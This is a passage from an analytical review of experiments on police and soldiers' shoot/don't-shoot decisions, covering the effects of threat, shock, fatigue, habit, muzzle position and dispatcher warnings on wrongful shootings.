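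This explanation works only if shooting quickly prevented a hit, or if officers thought it did. If the cannon fired whatever they did, shooting a surrendering man gained them nothing. Researchers could test this explanation against the expectation account by asking officers to estimate what share of the suspects were armed. The cannon gave officers no reason to think that more suspects were armed, so those who were only trying to avoid being hit should estimate the share correctly, while those whose expectations had changed should overestimate it. A supervisor who approves targets from a safe room does not risk being hit, so a bias that comes only from that risk should disappear, but a bias that comes from expecting threats could remain.

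The third possibility is haste, which probably explains part of the result. If, with the cannon on, officers fired at whoever appeared without checking his hands in about an additional 7 percent of trials, that would account for the increase in false alarms. But if those shots were 100 milliseconds faster than the others, they would reduce the average time on armed trials by only about 7 milliseconds, and the actual reduction was 26. So the officers probably also hurried the shots for which they did wait to see a gun, which may be one reason their aim got worse.

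Haste and readiness to shoot are hard to separate in this task because officers hold fire by not pulling the trigger, so hurrying can only mean shooting sooner. If officers instead pressed one key to shoot and another to hold fire, haste alone should also make them fail to shoot armed suspects more often, whereas a greater readiness to shoot should make them fail less often. *The Anxiety Bias* reports that response times did not change when officers correctly held fire, but it is unclear what the researchers could have timed when nobody fired.

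In an experiment with a shock knife, officers under threat shot an approaching attacker earlier, but their judgments of his distance did not change. This also suggests that threat affects the response more than perception.

### Live opponents who shoot back

In the group's pilot study, *Effects of anxiety on handgun shooting behavior of police officers* (2010), seven officers did the same shooting exercise against an opponent who posed no threat and against one who occasionally shot back with colored soap cartridges. Under threat, the officers moved faster, made themselves smaller to avoid being hit and shot less accurately. Li and Cui report that the officers also blinked about three times per trial instead of once and were more likely to turn their backs on the opponent while reloading. Their eyes were closed 2.63 percent of the time, compared with 0.65 percent without the threat.

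Officers in the pilot always had a legitimate target, so the pilot provides no evidence about whom people shoot. It does show that threat can reduce what officers see, if only because they duck, turn away and shut their eyes. They had much less opportunity to do this in the cannon experiment, because they stood in one place, each trial lasted only moments, and they could not take cover. The finding that gaze hardly changed in that experiment may not hold for officers who can move around. Keeping their eyes closed for two percentage points more of the time is a small loss, though, unless the blinks tend to coincide with the shots.

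Two experiments published in 2017 also used soap cartridges. They compared firing at an armed assailant before stepping out of the line of fire with stepping first and then firing. In one, 15 experienced officers tried both strategies against an assailant who stood still and occasionally shot back. They preferred to step first, which left them less anxious, gave them more time to aim and made their shots more accurate. In the other, the same officers stood still and shot at the assailant while he used the two strategies in random order. They hit him more often when he stepped first, so the strategy that officers preferred also carried a greater risk of getting hit.

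These results are some evidence against the idea that officers under fire do whatever best protects them. They do not refute it, because a more accurate shot also has value and the officers had not seen the second experiment's results when they stated their preference. The results also complicate the idea that threat simply makes people quicker to shoot, because officers preferred to step aside before shooting when they could. Threat may strengthen whichever protective response is available, and shooting is the only one in an on-screen shoot/don't-shoot task.

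### Later evidence

The closest replication is the same group's 2015 training study, in which threat raised wrongful shootings from 9.74 to 16.51 percent. The increase is almost the same, which makes a chance result unlikely, but the effect could still depend on this particular procedure. In Li and Cui's review, whose searches ran to January 2026, all the experiments with the cannon come from this group, although the review would have excluded a replication without eye tracking.

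A broader meta-analysis, *Negative Consequences of Pressure on Marksmanship May be Offset by Early Training* (2022), found that pressure reduced shooting accuracy by 14.8 percent on average, sped up reactions and slightly increased wrong decisions. Each year of service was associated with 1.1 percent better marksmanship under pressure, but experience made no difference to decisions. The effect of pressure on accuracy is better established than its effect on decisions. For example, *Training with anxiety* (Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans, 2011) also found reduced accuracy in 27 officers whose opponent shot back.

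Li and Cui are more optimistic about experience. They cite a 2016 study by Landman, Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans. *The impact of personality traits and professional experience* compared regular officers with members of a specialized arrest unit. When opponents could shoot back, regular officers' anxiety ratings rose from 3.07 to 4.65, while the arrest unit's barely changed, from 1.88 to 1.99. The unit's shooting accuracy was also almost constant, at 81.6 and 81.4 percent. Li and Cui conclude that experience protects officers' decisions from stress, but these figures measure anxiety and marksmanship, not decisions. They are compatible with the meta-analysis, in which experienced officers aimed better under pressure but did not make better decisions. It is also unclear how much of the unit's calm came from experience, since calm people may be more likely to join such a unit or pass its selection.

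Other research has looked at how officers' stress relates to their errors, without varying the threat. Force Science's *New Study Stress Training and the Objective Reasonableness Standard* describes a scenario in which more than a quarter of officers made at least one error in using lethal force. Officers with stronger physical stress reactions made about six times as many of these errors. This is consistent with stress harming decisions, but performing badly may instead have made officers more stressed. The error figures also don't separate wrongful shootings from failures to shoot.

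Threat does not always make officers shoot too soon. Heusler and Sutter cite research in which Norwegian officers in real confrontations tended to hold fire until an attack had begun, even when waiting put them in avoidable danger. A wrongful shot in the cannon experiment was only an error, but in a real confrontation it can kill someone and end the officer's career, which gives officers a strong reason to wait.

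## Soldiers and police recruits under threat of electric shock

If officers facing the cannon shot more surrendering suspects only to protect themselves, the effect should weaken when shooting wrongly brings them as much pain as failing to shoot. Several research teams have used electric shocks as the penalty for both errors in experiments with soldiers and police recruits. Most found more wrongful shots under threat, but the team with the most participants did not.

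### Soldiers in the quarry simulator

*Intra-Individual Variability in Vagal Control Is Associated With Response Inhibition Under Stress*, by Derek Spangler and colleagues, reports on 25 US soldiers in the Army's 300-degree quarry simulator. In one condition, soldiers received a brief shock from a belt around the waist when they made an error, and in the other they received a vibration. Each condition contained 64 pairs of friends and 64 pairs that included a foe.

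The soldiers fired on 12 percent of the friendly pairs when the penalty for an error was a vibration and on 16 percent when it was a shock, a difference of about two and a half false alarms per soldier. If shock made no difference, a gap this large would occur in only about two experiments in a thousand. The count probably leaves out some friendly fire, because shooting a friend who stood next to a foe seems to have counted as a miss rather than a false alarm.

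Spangler and colleagues call this a failure of response inhibition, the ability to withhold or stop a prepared action. But the paper gives no hit rates, so it is unclear, as in the cannon experiment, whether the soldiers became more ready to shoot or worse at telling friend from foe. The cut-off moved 0.18 standard deviations closer to the peak of the curve for friends, compared with 0.28 in the cannon experiment.

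Gamble, Vettel and colleagues (2018), in *Different profiles of decision making and physiology under varying levels of stress*, applied signal detection theory to what looks like the same experiment. Their 26 male military personnel also made more false alarms when errors brought shocks, and they report that differences in the men's criterion were associated with differences in physiology. This is probably not an independent replication. Four of the Spangler paper's five authors also worked on this one, and Spangler's team also had 26 men after losing seven of the original 33 to equipment faults. Spangler's team then removed one more, whose scores had changed by an extreme amount between conditions.

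Both papers describe the soldiers' response to stress as adaptive. Spangler and colleagues suggest that weaker inhibition helps people defend themselves against immediate danger. That may be true in an ambush, but in this task every false alarm brought another shock. Their evidence comes from high-frequency heart rate variability, a measure of how strongly the vagus nerve is slowing the heart. Soldiers whose heart rate variability changed more between rest, training and the two test conditions also showed a larger fall in correct rejections under shock (r = −0.45). With 25 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.07 to −0.72. The researchers also expected the resting level to matter, but it was not significantly related to the fall.

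A simpler explanation is that soldiers believed shooting would protect them. Patton (2013), in *How real is good enough?*, compared the effects of shocks, a life bar and no feedback in a 300-degree simulator. Participants made more wrong decisions when they could get a shock, although Patton had expected them to do better. Patton says people sometimes call this pattern "spray and pray". According to Cantelon and colleagues, many of Patton's participants said in interviews afterwards that they had shot at all the targets because they felt this gave them a better chance of not being "shot". This can only partly explain what Spangler's soldiers did, though, since they still held fire on most friendly pairs.

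### From freezing to firing

Threat can make people stop moving before it makes them shoot. *Freeze for action* (Roelofs, 2017) describes how a man with a knife attacked a Dutch police officer inside a police office in 2007. She froze for a moment and then shot him dead. She might have escaped serious injury if she had shot at once, but more people might have been hurt if she had frozen for longer.

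Hashemi and colleagues gave 22 civilians and 54 Dutch police recruits a shooting task. When an opponent appeared, participants' hearts slowed while they waited for him to draw a gun or a phone. The recruits' hearts slowed more when the opponent was one who could bring a shock. The recruits also did the task standing on a platform that measures body sway, and they swayed least while waiting under threat. Once the opponent drew, their hearts sped up, more so under threat and more so when he held a gun. Threat began to affect this speeding-up two to three seconds after the draw. Participants had about half a second to shoot, so the faster heartbeat came too late to have caused the decision.

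Brain scans suggested how the first stage prepares people for the second. Participants waiting under threat had more activity around the periaqueductal gray, a small midbrain region that controls freezing in rodents. Those with more of this activity were faster when they shot correctly. The correlation between activity and response time was −0.43 in the civilians and −0.37 in the recruits. When it was time to shoot under threat, activity rose in the perigenual anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain. The researchers think this region helps people switch from freezing to action. Its activity did not correlate with participants' behavior or the change in their heart rate, so the evidence for this role is the timing of the activity and similar findings in rodents.

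Roelofs describes freezing as a brake on a body that is already prepared to move. The muscles are tense, and action can follow quickly once the brake comes off. An experiment by Gladwin and colleagues, which Roelofs summarizes, supports this view. Participants were armed and could shoot the opponent in one condition, and were unarmed and could not prevent the shock in the other. Freezing was stronger when participants were armed, the opposite of what would be expected if it were a sign of helplessness. Their hearts also slowed further as the moment to respond came closer.

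This account better explains why threat makes people shoot faster than why it makes them shoot the wrong person. In both of Hashemi's groups, midbrain activity during the wait was unrelated to how fast participants responded when they made errors. A shot prepared in advance may be harder to stop, but these correlations don't test that.

Freezing may also change what people see. In an experiment described by Roelofs, Lojowska and colleagues asked people to judge which way a striped patch tilted. Under threat of shock, participants got better at judging patches with broad stripes and worse at judging those with fine stripes, and the improvement was larger in people whose hearts slowed more. A frightened officer might therefore notice a raised arm sooner but find it harder to tell a small pistol from a phone. This is only a guess about shooting, since participants did not have to identify objects,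 but it is a reason not to assume that threat affects only the criterion.

### Why the recruits fired sooner

In Hashemi's study, threat of shock made correct shots faster and more frequent among both recruits and civilians when the opponent drew a gun. When he drew a phone, the recruits shot him more often under threat (p = 0.008), but the civilians showed no reliable change (p = 0.51).

The researchers did not compare police recruits with civilians directly, so the results do not show that recruits are more prone to shoot. There were also only 22 civilians, and in a group that small an effect as large as the one in the recruits would reach significance only about four times in ten.

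The rise in correct shots also needs careful interpretation, because a shot counted as correct only if the participant fired before the opponent did. The software kept adjusting when the opponent fired, based on each participant's typical speed across both conditions, so that the opponent would fire first about half the time. Participants who sped up under threat would therefore fire first more often in that condition, and less often in the safe one, even if they recognized no more guns. For the same reason, these rates can't be used as hit rates to calculate d′ and c.

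The deadline also gave participants a good reason to hurry. A false alarm and a late shot brought the same shock, but each recruit faced about 35 guns under threat and was too slow for roughly half of them. False alarms seem to have been rare, since nearly all the phone trials remained after the researchers removed errors. Almost all of the shocks therefore came from slowness. A recruit who got ready earlier, and so avoided three late shots but made one extra false alarm, would have received two fewer shocks. Punishing both errors equally didn't remove the incentive to shoot fast, and the recruits may have responded to it as sensibly as the officers facing the cannon.

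Spangler's soldiers had less reason to hurry because they had two seconds to respond, which is usually long enough to aim and fire. This makes it harder to explain their extra false alarms as a sensible way to avoid pain, although a mistaken belief like the one Patton's participants described could still explain them.

### No change in 79 soldiers

Cantelon and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 79 male US soldiers. Participants first learned to recognize an enemy and a friendly camouflage pattern. They then used the patterns to decide whether a virtual soldier walking toward them was an enemy. The researchers made some figures ambiguous by overlaying the two patterns, so an ambiguous enemy might wear 65 percent enemy camouflage and 35 percent friendly. Misses and false alarms brought a shock in one session and a vibration in the other, on separate days.

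| Session | Hits, clear pattern | False alarms, clear pattern | Hits, ambiguous pattern | False alarms, ambiguous pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 82% | 12% | 77% | 27% |
| Vibration | 64% | 11% | 81% | 29% |

Shock had no significant effect on d′ or c. Average d′ was 1.4 with shock and 1.1 with vibration (p = 0.064), so the soldiers were, if anything, slightly better at telling friend from enemy under threat of shock. Ambiguity had a much clearer effect, more than doubling false alarms in both sessions and moving c toward shooting.

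The researchers interpret this as a bias toward treating uncertain figures as enemies. Alternatively, soldiers may have taken any trace of the enemy pattern as a sign of an enemy. Blended camouflage contains such a trace, so a friend wearing it would look more like an enemy even to a soldier who required as much evidence as before. Neither explanation obviously explains why soldiers shot just 64 percent of the clearly marked enemies when expecting only a vibration. With so few trials, that figure may be partly chance.

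The soldiers were less confident in their decisions with shock than with vibration, averaging 3.3 rather than 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, but their decisions were apparently no worse. With shock, they also shot enemies about 5 percent farther away, which means they decided sooner. The difference in confidence is much more solid than the difference in distance, which is shaky because shock had no overall effect on it in the analysis that also took ambiguity into account.

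The shocks probably did not frighten the soldiers much. On a questionnaire scored from 20 to 80, their anxiety averaged 33 after the shock session and 32 after the vibration session, both of which count as low. They completed it about five minutes after the task, so some anxiety could have faded. But each man had also chosen the strongest shock he would accept, and the researchers normally set the belt one level below that. Before the shooting task, the soldiers had spent about 20 minutes on memory and navigation tasks in which errors also brought shocks, so some may have got used to the shocks. Heart rate during the shooting task averaged 90 beats per minute with shock and 83 with vibration, though part of that difference existed before the session began.

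The vibration is a less convincing explanation for the lack of an effect, because Spangler's team used vibration too and did find an effect. The vibration also told soldiers that they had made a mistake, which may have put them on edge in both sessions. That could help explain why the result differs from Patton's, since Patton compared shock with a life bar and no feedback.

The small number of trials, 15 per soldier in each session, matters more. If about half of the figures were friends, the margin of error for the difference in the group's average false alarm rate is at least four or five percentage points. The observed rate was half a point lower under shock. This is just about compatible with the four-point rise in Spangler's soldiers, but it fits poorly with a rise as large as the 6.5 points in the cannon experiment. Punishing soldiers' errors with a shock evidently does not always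 produce a large increase in false alarms.

### When shock helps people hold back

Cantelon and colleagues cite several experiments, by Robinson, Torrisi, Grillon and others, in which threat of shock made people better at withholding a response. Participants did a go/no-go task, responding to most of the things they saw but holding back when a rare "no-go" signal appeared. The shocks came unpredictably, regardless of how well participants performed. Participants mistakenly responded to the no-go signal less often when they might get a shock than when they knew they were safe.

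One likely reason is that errors in this task come largely from habit. After pressing the button many times in a row, people tend to press it again without looking properly. Anxiety makes them more alert, which helps them notice the rare exception. And since no response can prevent the shock, they gain nothing by pressing sooner. But when shocks follow slow or missed shots, people are more alert and also have a strong reason to act.

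Participants may also simply have become more reluctant to press. If so, they should have missed more of the signals that called for a response.

Cantelon and colleagues suggest that both effects may have occurred in their experiment and canceled out. Soldiers could usually tell whether they were about to make an error when the camouflage was clear, so the shocks were more predictable than when it was ambiguous. If this is right, shock should have made soldiers more ready to shoot at clear patterns and more careful with ambiguous ones. The averages differ in this direction, mainly because of the low hit rate for clear enemies under vibration, but the difference was not statistically reliable, so the explanation is possible but has little support.

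### Which features of the threat seem to matter

| Experiment | What brought the shock | Comparison | Wrongful responses under threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spangler and colleagues, 25 soldiers | Shooting a friend or missing a foe | Vibration for errors | Rose from 12% to 16% |
| Hashemi and colleagues, 54 recruits | Wrong, early or late responses | On-screen message | Rose |
| Hashemi and colleagues, 22 civilians | Wrong, early or late responses | On-screen message | No reliable change |
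| Cantelon and colleagues, 79 soldiers | Shooting a friend or missing an enemy | Vibration for errors | No reliable change |
| Go/no-go experiments | Nothing the participant did | Safe periods | Fell |

Whether threat increases or reduces wrongful responses seems to depend most on whether people think they can prevent the pain, and whether they think shooting would prevent it. Wrongful responses fell only where participants could not influence the shocks. They rose among the recruits, who could avoid most of their shocks only by being quicker, and among soldiers who may have believed that shooting would protect them.

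A shock given for an error is both easier to foresee and easier to avoid than a random one, though researchers often describe the difference as one of predictability. The chance to avoid the shock seems more likely to make people shoot, because knowing when a shock will come does not by itself give them a reason to fire. The strength of the threat probably matters too, since the soldiers who reported hardly any extra anxiety showed no increase in false alarms.

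These conclusions are tentative because the tasks differ in other ways. In go/no-go tasks, pressing becomes a habit and the no-go signal is rare, whereas participants in the shooting tasks had to hold fire on about half of the trials. That difference, rather than the shocks, could explain the opposite results. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same shooting task and pairing the participants. One member of each pair would get shocks for errors, and the other would get shocks at the same moments regardless of what they did. If control over the shocks matters, only the first member should shoot more friends.

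A third group could get shocks only for shooting friends. If people under threat are just trying to avoid pain, this group should become more reluctant to shoot. If fear itself makes people readier to shoot, the group should still shoot more friends than people who face no shocks do. The result matters for supervisors, because someone approving targets while shells land nearby may be in danger that no decision about a target can reduce.

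## Short response windows and stopping a prepared shot

Officers shot 12 percent of surrendering suspects even when the cannon was off, and soldiers in the quarry simulator fired on 12 percent of friendly pairs when the only consequence of an error was a vibration. Threat can't explain those errors, but a short time limit might. It leaves people little time to look, and they cope by preparing the shot before they know whether they will need it.

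### How much time an officer has

The figures of 360 milliseconds for a suspect's shot and 380 for an officer's shot in response come from *Reasonableness and Reaction Time* (Blair, Pollock and colleagues, 2011). In the study, 24 officers, mostly from tactical teams, went through classrooms in an abandoned school where 30 students played armed suspects. The officer aimed at the suspect from ten feet away and ordered the suspect to put the gun down. Four in five suspects had been told to try to shoot the officer instead, whenever they chose. Both sides fired wax marking cartridges.

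The researchers timed both shots from the first movement of the suspect's gun hand. The 360 and 380 milliseconds are averages for suspects who began with the gun pointing at the ground. Including suspects who held the gun to their own heads, the averages were 380 and 390. The suspect fired first in 49 percent of the 159 usable exchanges and the officer in 39 percent, and the rest were ties. The times came from video at 30 frames per second, so the gap between the suspects' and officers' averages was shorter than one frame. The researchers consider the test conditions close to a best case for the officers, because they knew they would meet a gun, the rooms were well lit and nobody moved around.

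Moving the finger takes up little of an officer's response time. In an earlier experiment that Blair and colleagues describe, officers fired 310 milliseconds after a light came on, and the movement took only 80 of those. When officers had to interpret several rows of lights before deciding, they needed 560 milliseconds. Although the lights were unlikely to frighten them, 9 percent fired when they should have held fire, and 4 percent failed to fire when they should have.

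Yet Blair's officers did not fire in any of the 48 exchanges in which the suspect surrendered. They could already see the gun and only had to notice whether the suspect was raising it, which is much easier than telling a phone from a pistol as it leaves a pocket. A short response window probably does the most harm when the evidence is unclear or arrives late.

### Failing to see and failing to stop

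One way a short response window can cause false alarms is by leaving people less time to gather evidence. If each moment of looking adds an equal amount of fresh, noisy information, d′ grows with the square root of the looking time. A person with a d′ of 2.46 and a neutral criterion shoots 11 percent of unarmed figures. Halving the looking time lowers d′ to 1.74 and raises that rate to 19 percent. Misses rise by the same amount, so having less evidence does not by itself favor shooting.

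People can also shoot an unarmed person because they fail to cancel a shot they have already begun. Suppose an officer who expects a gun starts to shoot as soon as the suspect's hand moves, and his own gun fires 400 milliseconds later. He recognizes that the suspect is holding a phone after 250 milliseconds, but canceling the shot takes another 200. The cancellation comes 50 milliseconds too late, so he shoots the suspect even though he has correctly recognized the phone.

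The stop-signal reaction time is the time a person needs to cancel a response. Gladwin, Mobius and Vink (2019) note that it is one measure of impulsive responding. Experimenters can't time it directly, because a successful cancellation leaves no response to time. Instead, they ask people to respond quickly to one signal and sometimes follow it with a second signal that means "stop". The software delays the stop signal a little more after each success and a little less after each failure, until the person fails about half the time. Cancellation then takes effect at about the time of the person's median response. If the median response takes 450 milliseconds and the stop signal comes after 250 milliseconds on average, canceling takes about 200 milliseconds.

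Signal detection scores can't separate failing to see from failing to stop. A shot fired by someone who recognized the phone too late to stop counts as a false alarm, and it can lower d′ even if the person saw the phone clearly. The two failures need different remedies. A clearer image would help someone who can't see what the man is holding, but it would help the officer in the example only if it made the phone recognizable sooner.

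### When shooting becomes a habit

Wilson, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task*, tested whether people shoot friends because they have got used to firing. The Sustained Attention to Response Task is a go/no-go task in which people respond to every digit except 3. The researchers, in New Zealand, built two versions of it with live role-players and infrared guns.

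In one task, students walked around a floor of a building and shot anyone wearing a hat. In the other, they watched a doorway 5.8 meters away. A masked figure appeared there for 1.5 seconds, wearing his cap forward if he was a friend and backward if he was a foe.

| Task | Share of foes | Friends shot |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing rooms, 7 students | 11% | 3.6% |
| Clearing rooms, 7 students | 50% | 4.8% |
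| Clearing rooms, 7 students | 89% | 23.5% |
| Watching a doorway, 13 students | 11% | 1.2% |
| Watching a doorway, 13 students | 89% | 32.7% |

The samples are small. Each student clearing rooms met only four friends in the condition with the most foes, so 23.5 percent is six or seven wrong shots in total. *Friendly Fire in a Simulated Firearms Task* (Wilson, Head and Helton, 2013) appears to report on the same 13 students at the doorway, so it is not separate confirmation.

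Some increase in the share of friends shot would be sensible, because a figure is more likely to be a foe when nearly all of them are, but this explains only a small part of the increase. In the doorway task with few foes, the students' average rates correspond to a d′ of about 4.5. If both errors were equally bad, people who could tell friends from foes that well should have shot only about 4 percent of friends when 89 percent of figures were foes, but the students shot a third.

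Wilson and colleagues conclude that the students could not stop a shot that had become automatic. The caps were equally visible in both conditions, which supports this. Students who fired faster also shot more friends (r = −0.64), but this may also be because they fired before checking the cap. Asking students immediately after each wrong shot whether they had noticed the cap would help distinguish these explanations.

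Getting used to firing probably explains little of what happened in the cannon and shock experiments. About half of the figures in those simulators were threats, and at that proportion the New Zealand students shot hardly more friends than when foes were rare. Officers may still have prepared their shots because they had so little time.

### Mentally tired soldiers

In *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance*, Head, Tenan and colleagues (2017) moved the habit task to a live-fire range. Twenty US infantry soldiers shot from a foxhole at silhouettes that popped up for 600 milliseconds at 25, 50 or 100 meters. White bars formed a T on the 80 percent of silhouettes that were targets, and one bar was tilted on the rest. Before shooting, the soldiers spent 49 minutes on the digit task on one day and watched a documentary about trains on another.

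| Measure | After the digit task | After the documentary |
|---|---|---|
| No-shoot silhouettes fired at | 48% | 32% |
| Targets not fired at | 7% | 6% |
| Hit proportion | 76% | 78% |
| Response time | 792 ms | 795 ms |

Tired soldiers aimed as well as rested ones and were just as fast, but they fired at 50% more of the silhouettes they should have spared, which a marksmanship test would not have shown.

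Head and colleagues attribute the errors to weaker response inhibition, and they cite earlier work in which people often saw the no-shoot signal and responded anyway. But tired soldiers may also have looked less carefully at the bars. The errors may also have come from habit rather than fatigue, because the digit task had just given the soldiers 49 minutes of practice at responding to nearly everything. A tiring task without fast responses, such as difficult arithmetic, would have been a better test of the effect of fatigue.

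Biggs and Pettijohn (2022), in *The role of inhibitory control in shoot/don't-shoot decisions*, offer more direct evidence that the ability to stop matters. Participants took a set of go/no-go and stop-signal tests, then went through military training scenarios with realistic weapons. The researchers derived five abilities from the tests, including stopping and response speed. Stopping ability better predicted whether someone would shoot a person they should have spared, while response speed better predicted how many lethal rounds they fired.

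These relationships held after the researchers controlled for marksmanship and the number of shots fired, so poor stoppers did not shoot the wrong people merely because they fired more often. The results are still correlations. Generally careful people might be better at both stopping and sparing bystanders, without one causing the other.

### Whether threat makes stopping harder

Van Peer, Gladwin and Nieuwenhuys (2018), in *Effects of Threat and Sleep Deprivation on Action Tendencies and Response Inhibition*, measured stopping and wrongful shots in the same task. Fifty-two students faced two opponents in a parking garage on a computer screen. The opponent drew a gun in 85 percent of trials and a phone in the rest. In about a quarter of the gun trials, he then put the gun down, which was the signal to stop. Any error triggered a burst of noise, which was painfully loud (97 decibels) with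 one opponent and quiet with the other.

The threat of the loud noise made the students shoot about 19 milliseconds sooner and take about 10 milliseconds longer to cancel a shot, judging by the paper's coefficients. Together these changes leave nearly 30 milliseconds less for stopping. Yet the students did not shoot significantly more men with phones. Their d′ was slightly lower under threat (p = 0.059), and their criterion did not reliably change.

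The experiment may have had too little data to detect an increase in false alarms, since each student saw only about 27 phones with each opponent. Students who were slower to cancel a shot shot more men with phones (correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4), so a large enough delay in stopping should increase false alarms. Van Peer and colleagues suggest instead that students took care because accurate responses spared them the noise. That may be part of the reason, but the recruits in Hashemi and colleagues' experiment could also avoid pain by responding correctly, and they shot more men with phones under threat.

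More than half of the students had slept only about five hours a night for three nights. They discriminated less well than the other students (their d′ was about 0.4 lower), but their criterion was similar and threat did not affect them more.

Threat may not reliably slow stopping. Van Peer and colleagues report that most earlier experiments also found slower stopping, but some found no change and others found faster stopping. Rovers (2019), in *Does stop-signal training improve response inhibition and reduce shooting errors*, used an adapted version of the same task and found no effect of threat on stopping before any training (p = 0.87). The strength of the threat may explain some of the disagreement. In work that van Peer and colleagues cite, pictures associated with shocks slowed stopping, while fearful faces, a much milder threat, made it faster.

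### Holding the gun lower

In 2016, police in El Cajon, California, ordered Alfred Olango to take his hand out of his pocket while one officer pointed a gun at him. He pulled out a vaping device and held it out in both hands, and the officer shot and killed him. Taylor (2021), in *“Engineering Resilience” Into Split-Second Shoot/No Shoot Decisions*, uses this case to introduce an experiment on where officers point their guns. Taylor cites counts in which such mistakes made up 30 of 211 police shootings in Los Angeles and 35 of 385 in Philadelphia.

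Taylor randomly assigned 313 serving officers to different muzzle positions in a firearms simulator. KUNM, a New Mexico public radio station, described the scenario and results in 2020. A dispatcher reported a person with a gun near an empty house. The officer found someone with their hands in their pockets. After a short exchange, the person pulled out an object and pointed it. When the object was a phone, 64 percent of officers who had been aiming at the person fired, compared with 30 percent of those who had held the muzzle at about navel level. When it was a gun, officers using the lower position took 0.11 seconds longer to fire.

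This very large effect corresponds to a shift of 0.88 standard deviations away from shooting the man with the phone, about three times the size of the cannon's effect in the opposite direction. The race between shooting and stopping suggests how such a small delay could have this effect. In the earlier example, the shot came at 400 milliseconds and the cancellation at 450. If raising the gun took an extra 110 milliseconds, the shot would be delayed to 510 and the officer would stop in time.

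Taylor's explanation is also that officers gain a little time to recognize the object. But a lowered gun may help in other ways, such as by blocking less of the view or making officers feel less committed to firing. Researchers could test the time explanation by having officers aim a gun that takes 0.11 seconds longer to fire. If the explanation is right, those officers should make as few errors as officers who hold the muzzle low.

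### When the delay would cost lives

An extra 0.11 seconds is a lot in an exchange as close as those Blair and colleagues staged, though Taylor called it almost insignificant. Their officers fired first about 45 percent of the time, counting each tie as half a win. The spread of the differences in firing time suggests that this would have fallen to about 14 percent if every officer had fired 0.11 seconds later.

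But firing first would often not have saved the officers. When they were faster, it was by less than 0.2 seconds, and Blair and colleagues thought most suspects would still have fired. The delay causes a death only if the earlier shot would have stopped the attacker before he fired or spoiled his aim.

How much added risk to officers is worth accepting depends on what share of the people who pull something out are armed. Suppose that shooting an unarmed person and getting an officer shot are equally bad. In Taylor's scenario, the lower muzzle prevents 34 wrongful shootings per 100 people with phones. If half of the people are armed, the delay from the lower muzzle would do more harm than good only if it got an officer shot in more than 34 additional encounters per 100 with armed people. If nine in ten are armed, that threshold drops to about four per 100.

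The delay is therefore most likely to lead to deaths when an attack is nearly certain and the officer is close, without cover and able to stop the attacker with an immediate hit. Blair and colleagues advise officers to keep their distance and use cover, which also gives them more time to see what a person is holding.

The length of the delay matters too. *Action vs. Reaction*, an article on the site of the police-training company Lexipol, reports that officers who held the pistol behind the leg took 1.3 seconds to raise it, aim and fire. Blair's suspects needed less than a third of that time. An extra confirmation step could similarly protect a supervisor against a hasty approval, if the target cannot strike before the supervisor completes it.

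## Warnings received before the encounter

In *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac (2018) used a newspaper database to estimate that dispatchers had given US officers information before 64 percent of police shootings. That information often included whether the suspect was armed. The dispatcher in Taylor's muzzle-position experiment reported a gun to every officer, so the results can't show how much the report contributed. Taylor tested the report's effect in a separate experiment.

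### A trespass call and a phone

The fullest account of the experiment is Police1's *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions*, a reprint from Force Science, where Taylor is an instructor. The 306 officers came from 18 agencies in two states and had served 11 years on average. Each stood in front of a blank simulator screen with a laser pistol and heard a dispatcher describe a possible trespasser, a man walking around a house and looking in the windows. A hundred officers heard nothing more. Of the rest, half heard in an update on the way that the man appeared to be holding a gun, and half that he appeared to be talking on a cell phone.

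The screen then showed the man facing the officer with his hands in his jacket. After a few seconds he quickly pulled out his right hand and pointed either a phone, as if to film the officer, or a handgun. Taylor assigned both the update and the object at random.

| Update from the dispatcher | Officers who shot the man with the phone | Officers who shot the man with the gun |
|---|---|---|
| Appears to be holding a gun | 62% | 100% |
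| None | 28% | 100% |
| Appears to be talking on a phone | 6% | 100% |

Only about 50 officers in each group saw the phone, so the true difference between hearing about a gun and hearing no update could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 52 percentage points. Even 16 points would be a big effect. The observed difference corresponds to a 0.89 standard deviation shift in the cut-off toward shooting the man with the phone. Lowering the muzzle shifted it almost exactly as far in the other direction. A lower muzzle might therefore offset a false report of a gun, although the two scenarios were not identical.

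Every officer shot the man with the gun, so the gun update led to more wrongful shootings and no more hits. Its only possible benefit was speed. A late shot still counts as a hit in a simulator, but on the street the delay could get the officer killed. Taylor noticed that officers who had heard about a phone fired much later when the man drew a gun, but this was an informal observation without published times.

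Taylor thinks the cause is confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits an existing belief and overlook what doesn't. He also argues in *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020) that the results contradict the idea that officers always err on the side of their own safety. That second conclusion doesn't quite follow, because an officer who cared only about surviving would also relax after hearing about a phone, if he trusted the dispatcher. The results show that officers believed what they heard, but not how they weighed their own safety against the man's.

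Other simulator research gives mixed results. Forepaugh (2020), in *Implicit Attitudes, Explicit Attitudes, and Priming*, found that the threat indicated by a dispatch message affected officers' decisions more than the suspect's race did. But Mitchell and Flin (2007) found that officers briefed about a threat were not significantly more or less likely to shoot than officers given a neutral briefing. A general briefing about danger may have less effect than a specific claim about what a suspect is holding.

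### How a warning could change the decision

A report of a gun can make an officer believe the man is more likely to be armed, which should make the criterion more liberal. In an evidence accumulation model, the same belief would normally move the starting point closer to "shoot". The officer may also see whatever the man is holding, such as a dark phone, as more gunlike, which would move the drift rates for both guns and phones toward "shoot".

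All of these changes make c more negative, but fitting an accumulation model to response times can in principle distinguish them. A head start affects fast decisions most and matters less as evidence comes in, whereas a change in drift keeps influencing the decision for as long as the person looks.

Taylor's design can't distinguish between these explanations. Each officer made one decision, there are no published response times, and the perfect hit rates make any estimate of d′ or c unreliable.

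The officers' own explanations don't settle the matter either. According to Inlander's *Study*, a news article about the experiment, officers often told Taylor that they had fired or held fire because of how the man's hand came out of his pocket. None mentioned the dispatcher. Taylor concludes that the dispatcher's report shaped how they interpreted the movement. That may be right, but they could also have lowered their criterion for firing without realizing it.

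### What the fitted model attributed to the warning

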